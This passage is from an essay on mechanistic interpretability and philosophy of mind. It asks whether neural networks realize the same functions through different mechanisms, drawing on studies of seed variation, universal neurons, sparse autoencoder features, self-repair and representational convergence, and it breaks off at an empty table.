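When we do this to the permutation networks, some differences remain. A network that uses the standard representation can track where single objects go. Another representation, with 5 × 5 matrices, has a set of six points and sorts the 120 permutations into six cosets of 20, none of which corresponds to the position of a single object. Renaming the five objects cannot turn one scheme into the other, whereas with a prime modulus we can turn any frequency into any other. The networks that the combined account failed to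 explain may also work differently, but nobody has described their algorithm.

Language models that compose long sequences of permutations are a clearer case of two realizers. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained such models on sequences of 100 permutations of three or five objects and applied the same tests to all of them. Some models appeared to combine neighbouring permutations, then neighbouring results, and so on. Others first computed whether the final permutation was even or odd, then computed the rest in a similar way. A weighted sum of activations could distinguish even from odd in the early layers of the second group, but only in the last layer, or not at all, in the first.

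Sometimes two training runs differed only in the order of the data. Li and colleagues caution that their tests check necessary but not sufficient conditions for each algorithm, so the models' exact procedures may be more complicated. But the two groups also behaved differently on sequences longer than those in training. Models in the first group generally stayed accurate at greater lengths. Those in the second group could still tell whether the answer was even or odd at lengths where they no longer got the full answer right.

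## Language models retrained from different random seeds

Two networks whose training differs only in the order of the data can learn different ways of composing permutations. Researchers have also looked for such differences in language models trained on ordinary text, where nobody knows the algorithm in advance. They keep the architecture and the text fixed, change the seed, and compare the parts of the resulting models. Changing the seed is a small change, so a mechanism that doesn't reappear under a new seed is unlikely to appear in a model with a different architecture.

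### Matching attention heads

Bali and colleagues trained 1,210 small language models to find out whether the same attention heads appear each time. They used 26 configurations. Twenty-four had 2, 4 or 8 layers, 8 or 16 heads per layer, MLP blocks or none, and one of two training methods. Each of these had 50 runs that differed only in the seed. The other two were GPT-2-small with each training method, and had five runs each.

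They compared heads by their attention patterns. A head's pattern is a table with one row for each token in the prompt, listing the shares of attention that go to that token and the earlier ones. These tables refer to the tokens of the prompt, which are the same for every model. The comparison had four steps:

1. Run two models on the same prompt, and take a head from the first model and a head from the same layer of the second.
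2. Compute the cosine similarity of their attention patterns. This is 1 if the patterns are identical and 0 if the heads never attend to the same token.
3. Average the similarity over 100 prompts, repeat this for every head in that layer of the second model, and keep the best match.
4. Average the best-match scores over all the other runs. The result is the head's stability.

In an 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, the average stability was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. The 8- and 12-layer models were generally least stable around their middle layers, and the gap between the most and least stable layers grew with depth. Allowing a head to match heads in any layer raised the scores only slightly.

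A simple comparison helps to interpret the figure of 0.70. Suppose one head always attends to the previous token and another spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens so far. When they process the first token, both can attend only to that token. On a prompt of n tokens, their similarity is

√((1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) / n)

The formula gives 0.47 for 15 tokens and 0.25 for 80, roughly the range of lengths in the main set of prompts. So the heads in the fifth layer resemble their best matches much more than these two heads resemble each other. But the formula gives 0.68 for 5 tokens and 0.30 for 50, even though the two heads behave the same way at every length. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply when they lengthened the prompts from 5 to 50 words, and attributed this to more varied interactions between tokens. Part of the fall may instead come from the way the score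 depends on prompt length, even when the heads' behavior doesn't change.

The high scores in the first layer also call for some caution, because heads in early and late layers resemble their neighbours more than heads in the middle layers do. If all the heads in a layer are nearly alike, almost any of them will be a good match, so a stability of 1.0 doesn't show that each head has its own counterpart in the other model.

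Layers with larger query weights, which help determine where a head attends, tended to be less stable. This suggested that keeping weights small might help. One of the two training methods, AdamW, does this through weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. AdamW clearly raised stability in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all models without MLP blocks, and hardly affected how well the models predicted text. How much attention heads vary between runs therefore depends on the training method as well as on architecture and data, so applying a finding from one run to another also requires knowing how the models were trained.

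Bali and colleagues then removed heads one at a time and measured how much worse the model predicted text. In deeper layers, removing an unstable head tended to hurt prediction more than removing other heads in the same layer. If this is right, the heads that are most important to understand may be the ones that other runs tell us least about. But the evidence is weak, because the correlations were small and noisy and each layer had only 8 to 16 heads.

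The residual stream seemed more stable across seeds than the attention heads that write to it. However, the researchers measured the residual stream with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which tests whether two models treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. CKA ignores rotations, and its scores are not on the same scale as the similarity scores for the heads' attention patterns. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that studies often disagree about how alike two models are because they apply criteria of different strength. For example, changing all the distances between a model's internal states without changing their order leaves every input with the same nearest neighbours, but can lower the model's CKA score with another model. It is plausible that the residual stream is more stable than the heads, but comparing the two sets of scores can't show by how much.

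Renumbering and rotation don't change where a head attends, so the variation in attention patterns is not trivial in the way they are. It may still not amount to multiple realization, because Polger and Shapiro's size condition requires the difference to be larger than the variation among networks that work in the same way, and these experiments don't measure that variation. Two models could also do the same work but divide it differently among their heads.

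### When and where a mechanism appears

A mechanism can recur in some respects and not in others. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Sean Trott lists five ways in which components of two models might correspond:

- Function: they do the same job.
- Position: they are in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth.
- Development: they appear at a similar point in training.
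- Relations: they interact with other components in similar ways.
- Configuration: they occupy a similar region of the space of weights or activations.

Trott considers similar function the minimum for saying that two circuits do the same thing, and treats the other criteria as additional evidence. Induction heads do well on most of these criteria. They find an earlier occurrence of the current token and help predict that the token that followed it will come next. They appear in models of many sizes, at similar points in training and similar relative depths, and work together with heads that attend to the previous token.

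Trott studied how these previous-token heads develop and where they form, using nine seeds of each of four Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters. At 16 points in training, Trott ran the models on sentences from a collection of stories and recorded how much each head attended to the preceding token. In nearly every run, strong previous-token heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly two billion tokens. The curves of this attention over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. The heads' positions varied more. In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others.

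The agreement in timing is real, but it is easy to overrate. Each curve tracks the highest score of any head in the model, so it shows when some head began to attend to the previous token, but not whether the same head did so throughout. Also, any two curves that stay flat and then rise at about the same step will be highly correlated.

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, found a similar pattern for a more specific ability. The word "lamb" means food in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". To measure how well a model separates such meanings, they checked how well the distance between its internal states for the word in two sentences predicted people's ratings of how related the two uses were. In the main Pythia-14M model, two heads in layer 3 attended strongly to the preceding adjective. Disabling them reduced performance by about a fifth more than disabling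 other heads in the same layer.

Rivière and Trott then looked for the corresponding heads in nine more seeds. The largest changes in attention always came between steps 1,000 and 2,000, but the head that attended most to the adjective was in layer 3 in about half the runs and in layer 4 in the rest. They suggest that different mechanisms may produce the same capability even in models with the same architecture and training data.

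A change of layer is weak evidence that the mechanisms differ, because [two models can take the same steps in different layers](#). To establish a difference, researchers would have to find that the heads in layer 4 do something different from those in layer 3. Rivière and Trott disabled heads only in the main models, so their results for the other seeds can't show whether the mechanisms differ.

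Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite the lexical ambiguity study to argue that a scientific theory should describe mechanisms at a level of abstraction that doesn't vary between runs. If the neurons in a mechanism change from run to run, then "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" describes an implementation detail. They also point out that researchers who average over seeds have already decided, often without saying so, that the details of individual seeds are noise.

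This is good advice for a general science of language models, and it is close to Fodor's view of the special sciences. But a description can be stable across seeds just because it is vague, such as "some head attends to the previous token". And someone who has to monitor or repair one particular model often needs the details that vary between seeds.

### Neurons that recur

Because the neurons inside an MLP block can't be freely rotated, it makes sense to look for the same neuron in another run. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* introduced a score for this called excess correlation, which Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, applied to five runs of GPT-2-small. They recorded every neuron's activations on five million tokens. For each neuron in one model, they then computed

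excess correlation = best correlation with any neuron in the other model − best correlation after randomly rotating that model's layer

The second term estimates how good a match we would find if single neurons had no special role. Nandan and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. They also tried two other thresholds:

| Training steps | Universal at 0.4 | Universal at 0.5 | Universal at 0.6 |
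|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

Over 80% of universal neurons were still universal at the next checkpoint. The share was lowest in the early middle layers and above 90% in the last two layers.

The percentages depend heavily on the threshold, which has no natural value. The score also combines how well a neuron matches with whether the match depends on looking at single neurons. Suppose one neuron has a best correlation of 0.80 and a baseline of 0.20, while another has 0.90 and 0.45. The second neuron has the closer match, but only the first counts as universal, because its excess is 0.60 and the second's is 0.45. Since the score compares only single neurons, it would also miss a job that one neuron does in the first model and three neurons share in the second. Nandan and colleagues acknowledge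 that groups of neurons might be more informative.

If a neuron has no match in another model, that model may still perform the neuron's function. The 5.7% is better read as the share of neurons for which we have good evidence of an individual counterpart. For the other 94%, the models may use different mechanisms, or they may spread the same mechanism across their neurons differently.

Nandan and colleagues also set the universal neurons' outputs to zero, which changed the model's predictions substantially, especially when the neurons were in the first layer. They report that doing the same to all the non-universal neurons changed the predictions very little. This is surprising because the large majority of neurons are non-universal, and the experiment is worth replicating. Even if the result holds, it shows that universal neurons matter in each model, but not that two matched neurons have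 the same effect.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers often compare features instead. They commonly find these features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on the activations of a larger one. Its encoder measures how strongly each of many features is present, allowing only a few to be active at once. Its decoder gives each feature a direction and adds up the directions of the active features to reconstruct the original activations.

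A sparse autoencoder has its own random seed, so its features can vary even if the language model doesn't. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compares nine autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, trained on the same layer of one Pythia-160M model. Many features appeared in only one autoencoder, and adding more seeds reduced their number only slowly. Larger autoencoders shared a smaller fraction of their features, while longer training increased the overlap. The most frequently active features tended to appear in all nine.

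Estimates of how many features recur vary partly because researchers use different matching criteria. Some accept a match if two decoder directions have a cosine similarity above 0.5. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses a stricter test. It pairs features one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, and counts a feature as shared only if both pairings agree and both similarities exceed 0.7.

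In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in another autoencoder. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict text. The unstable ones had little individual effect and mostly responded to rare surface forms of words. But they weren't just noise. In a synthetic example with known features, different autoencoders found the same low-dimensional subspace but divided it into different directions, as two people might draw different axes on the same sheet of paper.

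These differences are between descriptions of a single language model, like the matrix and coset descriptions of one neuron, so they cannot be a case of multiple realization in the language model. A researcher who retrains both the language model and the autoencoder therefore needs to know how much the features would have changed if only the autoencoder's seed had changed.

### A rotation between seeds

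McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, argues that models trained from different seeds have the same features in their residual streams, up to a rotation. The evidence comes from nine seeds of Pythia-70m and several runs of a 104,448-parameter transformer that tracks nested brackets.

McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on one seed and used it to reconstruct the activations of another. The score was the explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average. McCann then found the rotation that best aligned the two models' activations on one batch of text, and repeated the test:

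| | Bracket model | Pythia-70m |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance before rotation | Negative at every internal point | −2.11 to 0.75 |
| Explained variance after rotation | 0.98 to 0.99 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Correlation of feature activity before rotation | 0.03 to 0.51 | 0.01 to 0.08 |
| Correlation of feature activity after rotation | 0.27 to 0.74 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The rotations looked random. For a rotation R of d coordinates, the squared distance between R and the identity matrix is 2d minus twice the sum of R's diagonal entries. In a random rotation, these entries are equally likely to be positive or negative and their sum is close to zero, so the distance is about √(2d). Pythia-70m has 512 coordinates, which gives 32.00, and the average measured distance was 31.99. We would expect this if training does not favor any particular set of axes in the residual stream.

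Two models that differ only by a rotation count as having the same mechanism, but the rotation matters in practice. If researchers found a direction that signals deception in one model, the same 512 numbers would probably give an unrelated direction in a model trained from another seed, so a detector would fail there unless they rotated it first. The same problem applies to steering vectors, which researchers add to activations to change a model's behaviour. McCann recommends rotating these vectors before using them on another seed, but the steering experiments tested only unrotated vectors, so they don't show that rotating them works.

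There are also reasons to doubt that the features are the same. In the bracket model, McCann's autoencoder explained 94% to 98% of the variance in random noise that had the same average and overall pattern of variation as the real activations. A rotation could therefore restore most of the score by aligning the main directions of variation, even if the individual features differed. Correlations of feature activity are a better test, and the rotation only partly restored them. In Pythia-70m, between 15% and 51% of features had a correlation above 0.5 after the rotation, depending on the layer.

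Another result is hard to reconcile with random rotations. When McCann trained a separate autoencoder on each seed, at least 98% of the decoder directions in the later layers of the bracket model had a match above 0.5 in another seed, before any rotation. Results were similar in the intermediate layers of Pythia-70m, where the average best match was above 0.9. If one model's features were randomly rotated copies of the other's, their directions should be nearly unrelated. With 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions, the best match would usually be below 0.2. One possible explanation is that the autoencoders started from the same random directions and stayed close to them. The high figures would then be weak evidence about the language models.

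A rotation probably accounts for much of the difference between models trained from different seeds. The claim that it accounts for nearly all of the difference is much less certain, and is based on models with at most about 70 million parameters.

### Similar patterns and causal roles

An attention pattern shows which tokens a head takes information from, but not what information it takes, what it adds to the residual stream, or whether later layers use the result. Two heads could both attend to the previous token, with one passing on that token's identity and the other passing on something that has no effect. Similarly, a correlation between two neurons shows that they are active on the same text, but each neuron's effect also depends on its outgoing weights.

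In Rivière and Trott's experiments, two heads in Pythia-14M both attended to "friendly" in "friendly lamb". When the researchers changed the phrase to "friendly sort of lamb", one head still attended to "friendly", while the other mostly attended to "of". The original sentences could not reveal this difference because the adjective always came immediately before the noun. In Pythia-410M, the researchers chose six heads largely because those heads attended to the informative word in many kinds of sentence. Disabling them had only a tiny effect on average, and no detectable effect on the layer that separated the meanings best.

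McCann used the bracket model to make a rare causal comparison between seeds. McCann aligned four retrained models with the original as closely as possible, then disabled ten components one at a time. If matched components had the same importance, the damage in one model should have predicted the damage in the other almost perfectly. The correlations were only 0.52 to 0.69, although the models behaved almost identically. This doesn't prove that the mechanisms differ, because the alignment was imperfect and only ten components were tested. But the low correlations are more worrying than a change of layer or a rotation, because they concern what the components do.

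On Kim's account, a realizer has to fill a causal role, so a match in activity can only suggest which heads might be realizers. A stronger test would disable matched heads in two language models and check whether the same predictions get worse. Researchers would also have to disable groups of heads, because several heads in the second model may do what one head does in the first, and any of them might be able to do it alone.

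## Several neuron groups with the same effect inside one model

If several heads in one model can each do the same job, that model may contain several realizers of one variable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes multiple realizability across types of physical structure, such as humans and octopuses, from multiple realizability within a single system over time, which it calls more radical.

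Kim's local reductions, which give humans and octopuses one bridge law each, have more trouble with variation within one system. Suppose one person's brain realizes hunger by state P₁ on Monday and by state P₂ on Tuesday. Then no law of the form "this person is hungry exactly when their brain is in P₁" is true, and choosing a narrower type of structure doesn't help. We could add dates to the law, but it would then become a list of realizers like Fodor's, for just one person. Ronald Endicott argued in 1993 that brains do vary in this way, since other neural structures can take over a function after an injury or when a task changes. Reductionists reply that such changes follow regular patterns, and that the recovered function is often worse and so may not be the same function.

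Horgan suggests that one person could have several realizers of the same state at the same moment. This case is even harder to handle, because the realizers can't be told apart by when they occur. A trained network is a good place to look for such a case, since its weights stay fixed from one question to the next.

### Scar and Simba

Yavuz started from a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire. The language model Qwen3-32B correctly answered a Lion King riddle with "Scar". When Goodfire removed a group of 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba", while removing 18 random neurons made little difference. The group affects the answer, but we don't know whether removing four of its neurons would have been enough, or whether removing other neurons could have had the same effect.

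Yavuz's two-step questions for smaller models included a similar riddle, "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The first step alone is "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", so copying its activations into the 12 chosen neurons should favour "Simba". The margin is the score of the correct answer minus that of the intermediate one, so the answer flips when the margin falls below zero. Yavuz measured the margin for all 4,096 subsets of each group:

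| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that all 12 neurons flip | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Questions that 12 random neurons flip | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Fewest neurons that turn Scar into Simba | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Fewest neurons that flip an answer, across questions | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| Flipped questions with two disjoint flipping subsets | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

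Disjoint subsets, which share no neurons, were more common when the model was less confident. They existed for 13 of the 15 flipped questions with a margin below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results and calls the finding exploratory.

Simple arithmetic would produce the same pattern. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.5. If the margin starts at 2, any five neurons flip the answer, so there are two disjoint groups that can do it. If it starts at 4, flipping the answer takes nine neurons, and any two groups of nine out of 12 must overlap. Each neuron has the same effect in both cases, so disjoint subsets may show how close an answer was to flipping rather than how many mechanisms the model has. *ApproxBrain* (2026) found a similar dependence on thresholds in a neural model constrained by a connectome,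 a map of the connections between real neurons. Only one of the smallest circuits it found met a strict limit on error, but at least three met a looser one.

Yavuz's measurements mostly fit this explanation. A model that added up the effects of single neurons accounted for 84% to 90% of the variation between subsets. But the neurons' effects also overlapped somewhat, since subsets had about a fifth less effect than the sum of their neurons' separate effects. In Llama-3.2-1B, the whole group typically lowered the margin by 1.89 times its starting value. Two disjoint flipping subsets must each lower the margin by more than its starting value, so their separate effects must total more than twice that starting value. So for at least two of the seven questions with such subsets, the two subsets' separate effects added up to more than the effect of the whole group.

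This is a small study by one author, with at most 11 questions per model and no model above 1.7 billion parameters. Yavuz identified the disjoint subsets from the margin alone and didn't check what the models would write. Yavuz did check the output for four groups of four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B on the Lion King question. All four groups produced "Simba", but they shared two neurons. Copying activations from an unrelated two-step question also lowered the margin, typically by 85% to 92%, so much of the effect may come from disrupting the correct answer rather than supplying the intermediate one.

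Another of Yavuz's experiments shows that a group of neurons can pass the usual causal checks without carrying the relevant information. Qwen3-0.6B had to choose between two cities in questions about capitals. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero lowered the margin between the cities by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The selected neurons' effects added up almost perfectly and carried over to reworded and new questions. But replacing their activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The model needs these neurons to answer well, but there is no evidence that they represent which city is the capital. Someone following Kim's method could easily mistake them for the state that fills that role.

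### Backups and counterweights

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) had earlier found signs of redundancy by disabling attention heads in GPT-2-small. The paper studied indirect object identification. When the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", three heads, called name movers, copy "Mary" to the output. Disabling all three reduced the gap between the model's scores for "Mary" and "John" by only 5%, because eight other heads compensated. Four of these backup heads closely resembled the name movers, but the other four behaved differently. For example, two attended equally to both names, and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses.

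The study suggested that dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, had trained the model to compensate. However, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. When they disabled an attention layer in the middle of the model, changes in later layers made up for about 70% of the lost effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair in several model families, but its size varied greatly between prompts. They estimated that the model's final rescaling step may account for 30% of it. This step divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, so if removing a head makes the stream smaller, what remains has more effect on the output, even if no other component takes over the head's function.

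Some AI safety researchers argue that this flexibility limits how far mechanistic explanations can help us predict and control models.

Self-repair can also come from components that were working against the one we removed. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the preference for the right answer. The researchers weakened these neurons' signal in steps and tested 81 later components. Of these, 68 responded roughly linearly, whereas a backup that switches on only in an emergency would do nothing at first and then respond abruptly. Of the 68, 52 were counterweights, which contribute more to the right answer as the main signal gets weaker.

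For example, suppose a neuron adds 5 points to the right answer and a counterweight responds by subtracting 1, for a margin of 4. If we remove the neuron, the counterweight stops subtracting, so the margin falls by 4 instead of 5. Nothing has taken over the neuron's function, though the smaller drop can look like a repair of a fifth of the damage.

Ahmad and colleagues extend this explanation to GPT-2-small, where seven of the ten heads they could test also responded linearly, but it seems incomplete there. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, found that the backup heads were already contributing 0.57 directly to the right name, and that disabling the name movers raised this to 1.68. The contribution grew gradually as more name movers were disabled. Ahmad and colleagues are probably right that nothing suddenly switches on, but a head that responds gradually can still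 take over another head's function.

It is unclear how common backups are in other models. Gong and colleagues used tasks with repeated text to search eight other models for heads that become more important after others fail. The heads they found restored more of the missing behaviour than random heads did in all eight models, but more than each model's next-strongest induction heads in only five. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the main circuit for animacy (whether something is alive) from each of four models. The same search method then found no strong, compact replacement, though it could have missed one spread over many connections. We also cannot assume that larger models have more backups. *Effective Does Not Mean Useful* (2026) measured how well one component can stand in for another, and found that similar gains from scale can come with very different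 growth in this kind of redundancy.

### Circuits that hardly overlap

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, claim that GPT-2 has several active mechanisms for the task with two names, not one mechanism and its backups. They searched for one circuit and then for a second, with a penalty for reusing the first one's connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. With every other connection switched off, each circuit always scored the right name above the wrong one.

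The circuits overlap little, but the few connections they share seem to account for most of their performance. Across 20 such circuits, only 11 connections appeared every time, but these 11 alone solved the task with over 90% accuracy. Three connections were enough for 86.7%. When the researchers excluded those three from the search, they could no longer find a good circuit for the whole task. Removing the first of the two original circuits from the model also reduced accuracy to about chance, although 93% of the second circuit's connections remained. A fully independent second circuit should have kept accuracy much higher.

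Chen and colleagues reply that none of the three connections is indispensable on its own. Removing any one from the full model left accuracy above 99%, although removing any two reduced it to about 31%. They also found circuits without the three connections when they searched separately on sentences with each order of names. But fixing the order makes the task easier, because if the recipient always comes first, a circuit can choose the first name without working out which name occurs twice. In Polger and Shapiro's terms, such circuits may not perform the same function.

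A circuit that works in isolation may also work differently from the intact model. The three connections run through a head that *Interpretability in the Wild* found to suppress names, so it normally works against the right answer. In the isolated circuit, the head receives no information about where to attend, so it presumably attends to all the words equally. It would then suppress "John", which occurs twice, more than "Mary", which occurs once. This would give the right answer by a method the intact model probably doesn't use.

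Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, give more evidence that different circuits need not be different realizers. They searched five Pythia models for circuits that copy a word from earlier in a sequence, using sets of common and rare words, and extracted 75. The circuits differed, even between repeated searches with equally common words. But connections found with one set of words also helped with the others, and in the four larger models a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal states between common and rare words also worked. The same methods detected a difference in small transformers that did use two rules, so they can detect separate mechanisms. As Méloux and colleagues found in toy networks, a search can return many circuits for one behaviour, so low overlap between two of them is weak evidence of two mechanisms.

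### Alternatives or parts

The best way to tell alternative realizers from parts of one distributed realizer is to remove the groups separately and then together. Suppose a model prefers the right answer by 4 points, and only groups A and B affect this preference. The table shows how far the margin would fall:

| Relation between A and B | Without A | Without B | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts whose contributions add up | 2 | 2 | 4 |
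| Alternatives, either of which is enough | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Successive steps of one mechanism | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B is a counterweight to A | 4 | −1 | 4 |

Margins are a better comparison than flipped answers, because flips also depend on how confident the model was to begin with. Yavuz's neurons look most like parts whose contributions add up. But the main experiment copied activations into the neurons to produce a wrong answer, which is different from removing groups that support the right one.

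The name movers and their backups look more like alternatives. Gong and colleagues found that disabling both groups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. They also disabled the name movers while holding the backups at their normal outputs, and the margin fell by a further 0.57. This second test can't rule out that the backups are a counterweight, because a counterweight held at its normal output would keep subtracting. Removing B after A is more informative because, as the table shows, it does no further damage if B is only a counterweight but a lot if B has taken over A's function.

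Two components with the same effect may still be realizers of the same kind. The four backup heads that closely resemble the name movers are additional realizers of the same kind. The head that tracks the subjects of clauses is a better candidate for a different kind. Researchers could test this with sentences in which the subject is no longer a reliable clue to the right name. *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026) recommends a similar test for movement, in which several sets of motor commands that achieve the same result are tried again under a changed load.

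Backup groups that matter mainly after damage are not a serious problem for Kim, because a local reduction can describe how the intact model works and add what happens when a part fails. Horgan's possibility requires an undamaged model to realize the same variable in different ways on different occasions. To look for this, researchers could remove each group and measure how much worse the model does on each input. If the output depended only on group A for some inputs and only on group B for others, and the two groups worked in different ways, even a reduction for that one model would need a list of realizers.

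## Models of different architecture and size

One variable may have several realizers within a single model, but models with very different designs may also share the same realizer. Some researchers expect this of the most capable models. If they are right, neural networks are a poor example of radical multiple realizability, the view that the realizers of a high-level kind can have nothing interesting in common.

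### The argument from universality

The argument can be set out like this:

1. If a high-level variable is radically multiply realizable, networks that differ in architecture, size and training should tend to realize it by different kinds of internal structure.
2. Capable networks that differ in these ways have converged on the same internal structure.
3. In each network, that structure fills the variable's causal role.
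4. So the variable has one type of realizer after all, and a single bridge law could connect them.

Premise 1 moves from what is possible to what we should expect to find. Training explores only a small share of the possible structures, and even if it always ended at the same one, others might do the job equally well. Convergence would show that the variable is not multiply *realized* in today's networks, but the variable could still be multiply *realizable*. The first point matters to anyone who wants to apply a finding about one network to another. The case against identifying higher-level kinds with lower-level ones requires only that multiple realization be possible.

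Showing a limit on what is possible would be a stronger result. That limit would have to come from the task, as in Cao's argument that few things can perform a demanding function.

### From curve detectors to Plato

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, proposed that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". Their evidence came from image classifiers. For example, neurons that respond to curves at a particular angle appeared in four different architectures. They called this evidence anecdotal and warned that two features can be highly correlated and still be different, such as detectors for fur and for the body of a dog. To establish universality, they wanted to find the same features in several layers of many models, and then show that the same pattern of weights connects them.

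*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) covers more networks, including those trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text, but explains less about how they work. It concerns only how networks represent their inputs, not their circuits. It proposes that these representations are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, much as Plato thought that one ideal reality lies behind what we perceive. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks represented images more similarly to one another. Language models that predicted text better also had representations more similar to those of vision models.

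Huh and colleagues suggest three causes:

- Many tasks: fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few.
- Capacity: if there is a best representation, a larger network is more likely to be able to reach it.
- Simplicity: training favours simple solutions, and does so more strongly in larger networks.

Only the point about many tasks comes close to a limit on what is possible, since the other two concern which solutions training produces. Capacity could work against convergence, because a larger network can fit the same data in more ways. Huh and colleagues rely on the preference for simplicity to counter this. They also restrict the argument to systems that perform many tasks. A network trained only to predict protein structures may share little with one trained only to keep a car in its lane.

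They prove convergence for an idealized case. Some networks learn by distinguishing observations that occur close together from observations paired at random. At best, the similarity that such a network assigns to observations a and b is, apart from a constant,

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))]

where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur together. If a and b occur together eight times as often as chance predicts, their similarity is log 8. Now suppose that every event has exactly one image and exactly one description. Two images then occur together as often as the two matching descriptions do, so a vision network and a language network learn the same similarities. Real captions leave things out, however, and one caption can fit many images, so the proof does not cover them.

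### Counting shared neighbours

We can't compare two networks coordinate by coordinate if they have different numbers of neurons. Most similarity measures instead compare how the networks arrange the same set of inputs. Huh and colleagues used the mutual nearest-neighbour score. For each input, they found the k closest inputs in each model and calculated the share that both models had in common. The score is the average of this share over all inputs.

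Suppose a vision model receives photographs, a language model receives their captions, and k is 1. The set contains a Volvo from the front, a Fiat from the side, a poodle and a terrier. Both models put the two cars together and the two dogs together, so the score is 1. We then add a Volvo from the side and a Fiat from the front:

| Input | Nearest in the vision model | Nearest in the language model | Share in common |
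|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo, front | Fiat, front | Volvo, side | 0 |
| Volvo, side | Fiat, side | Volvo, front | 0 |
| Fiat, front | Volvo, front | Fiat, side | 0 |
| Fiat, side | Volvo, side | Fiat, front | 0 |
| Poodle | Terrier | Terrier | 1 |
| Terrier | Poodle | Poodle | 1 |

The score falls to 2/6, or 0.33, although neither model has changed. The vision model groups cars by angle and the language model groups them by make, which made no difference when there were only two cars. If we count three neighbours for each car, both models again give the same neighbours for every car, because these are always the other three cars.

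The highest score that Huh and colleagues found between vision and language models was 0.16, using 1,024 captioned images and ten neighbours. This is well above the score of about 0.01 expected for unrelated models, but it means the models shared fewer than two neighbours in ten on average. Huh and colleagues left open whether this counts as strong alignment.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with larger sets. For one vision model and one language model, the score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pairs to 0.008 with 15 million. It stayed stable when they increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the set, or when they compared two models of the same type. They concluded that vision and language models agree about broad categories but organize the members of each category differently. They also found that the trend towards greater similarity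 levelled off in recent language models.

### Scores that rise with size

Some measures rise with the size of the models even if the models have nothing in common. One is CKA, which compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs. Shi and colleagues give its expected value when the inputs of one model are shuffled at random:

√(p₁ · p₂) / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of inputs, and p₁ and p₂ are the effective numbers of dimensions that the two representations use. With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated representations have an expected CKA of about 0.10 if each uses 100 dimensions, and about 0.39 if each uses 400. Researchers also often report the best score among all pairs of layers, which gives deeper models more chances of a high score, since two 12-layer models have 144 pairs and two 40-layer models have 1,600.

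Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for both effects. They repeatedly matched images with the wrong captions, recalculated the best score each time, and set the new zero at a level these shuffled sets rarely exceeded. The growth of CKA with model size then largely disappeared. What remained was agreement about which inputs are neighbours, but not about the distances to those neighbours. They therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge only on which inputs are close to each other.

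*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) disputes the claim that convergence is limited to relations between neighbouring inputs. It reports that convergence extends to relations across the whole set of inputs, but weakens as the criterion requires distances to match more closely.

### Which criteria hold

In October 2026, Shi and colleagues tested whether these studies really conflict or only apply criteria of different strength. Agreement on all distances is the strictest criterion, followed by agreement on their order and then on each input's neighbours. These are the main results for vision models compared with language models:

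| Criterion | Result |
|---|---|
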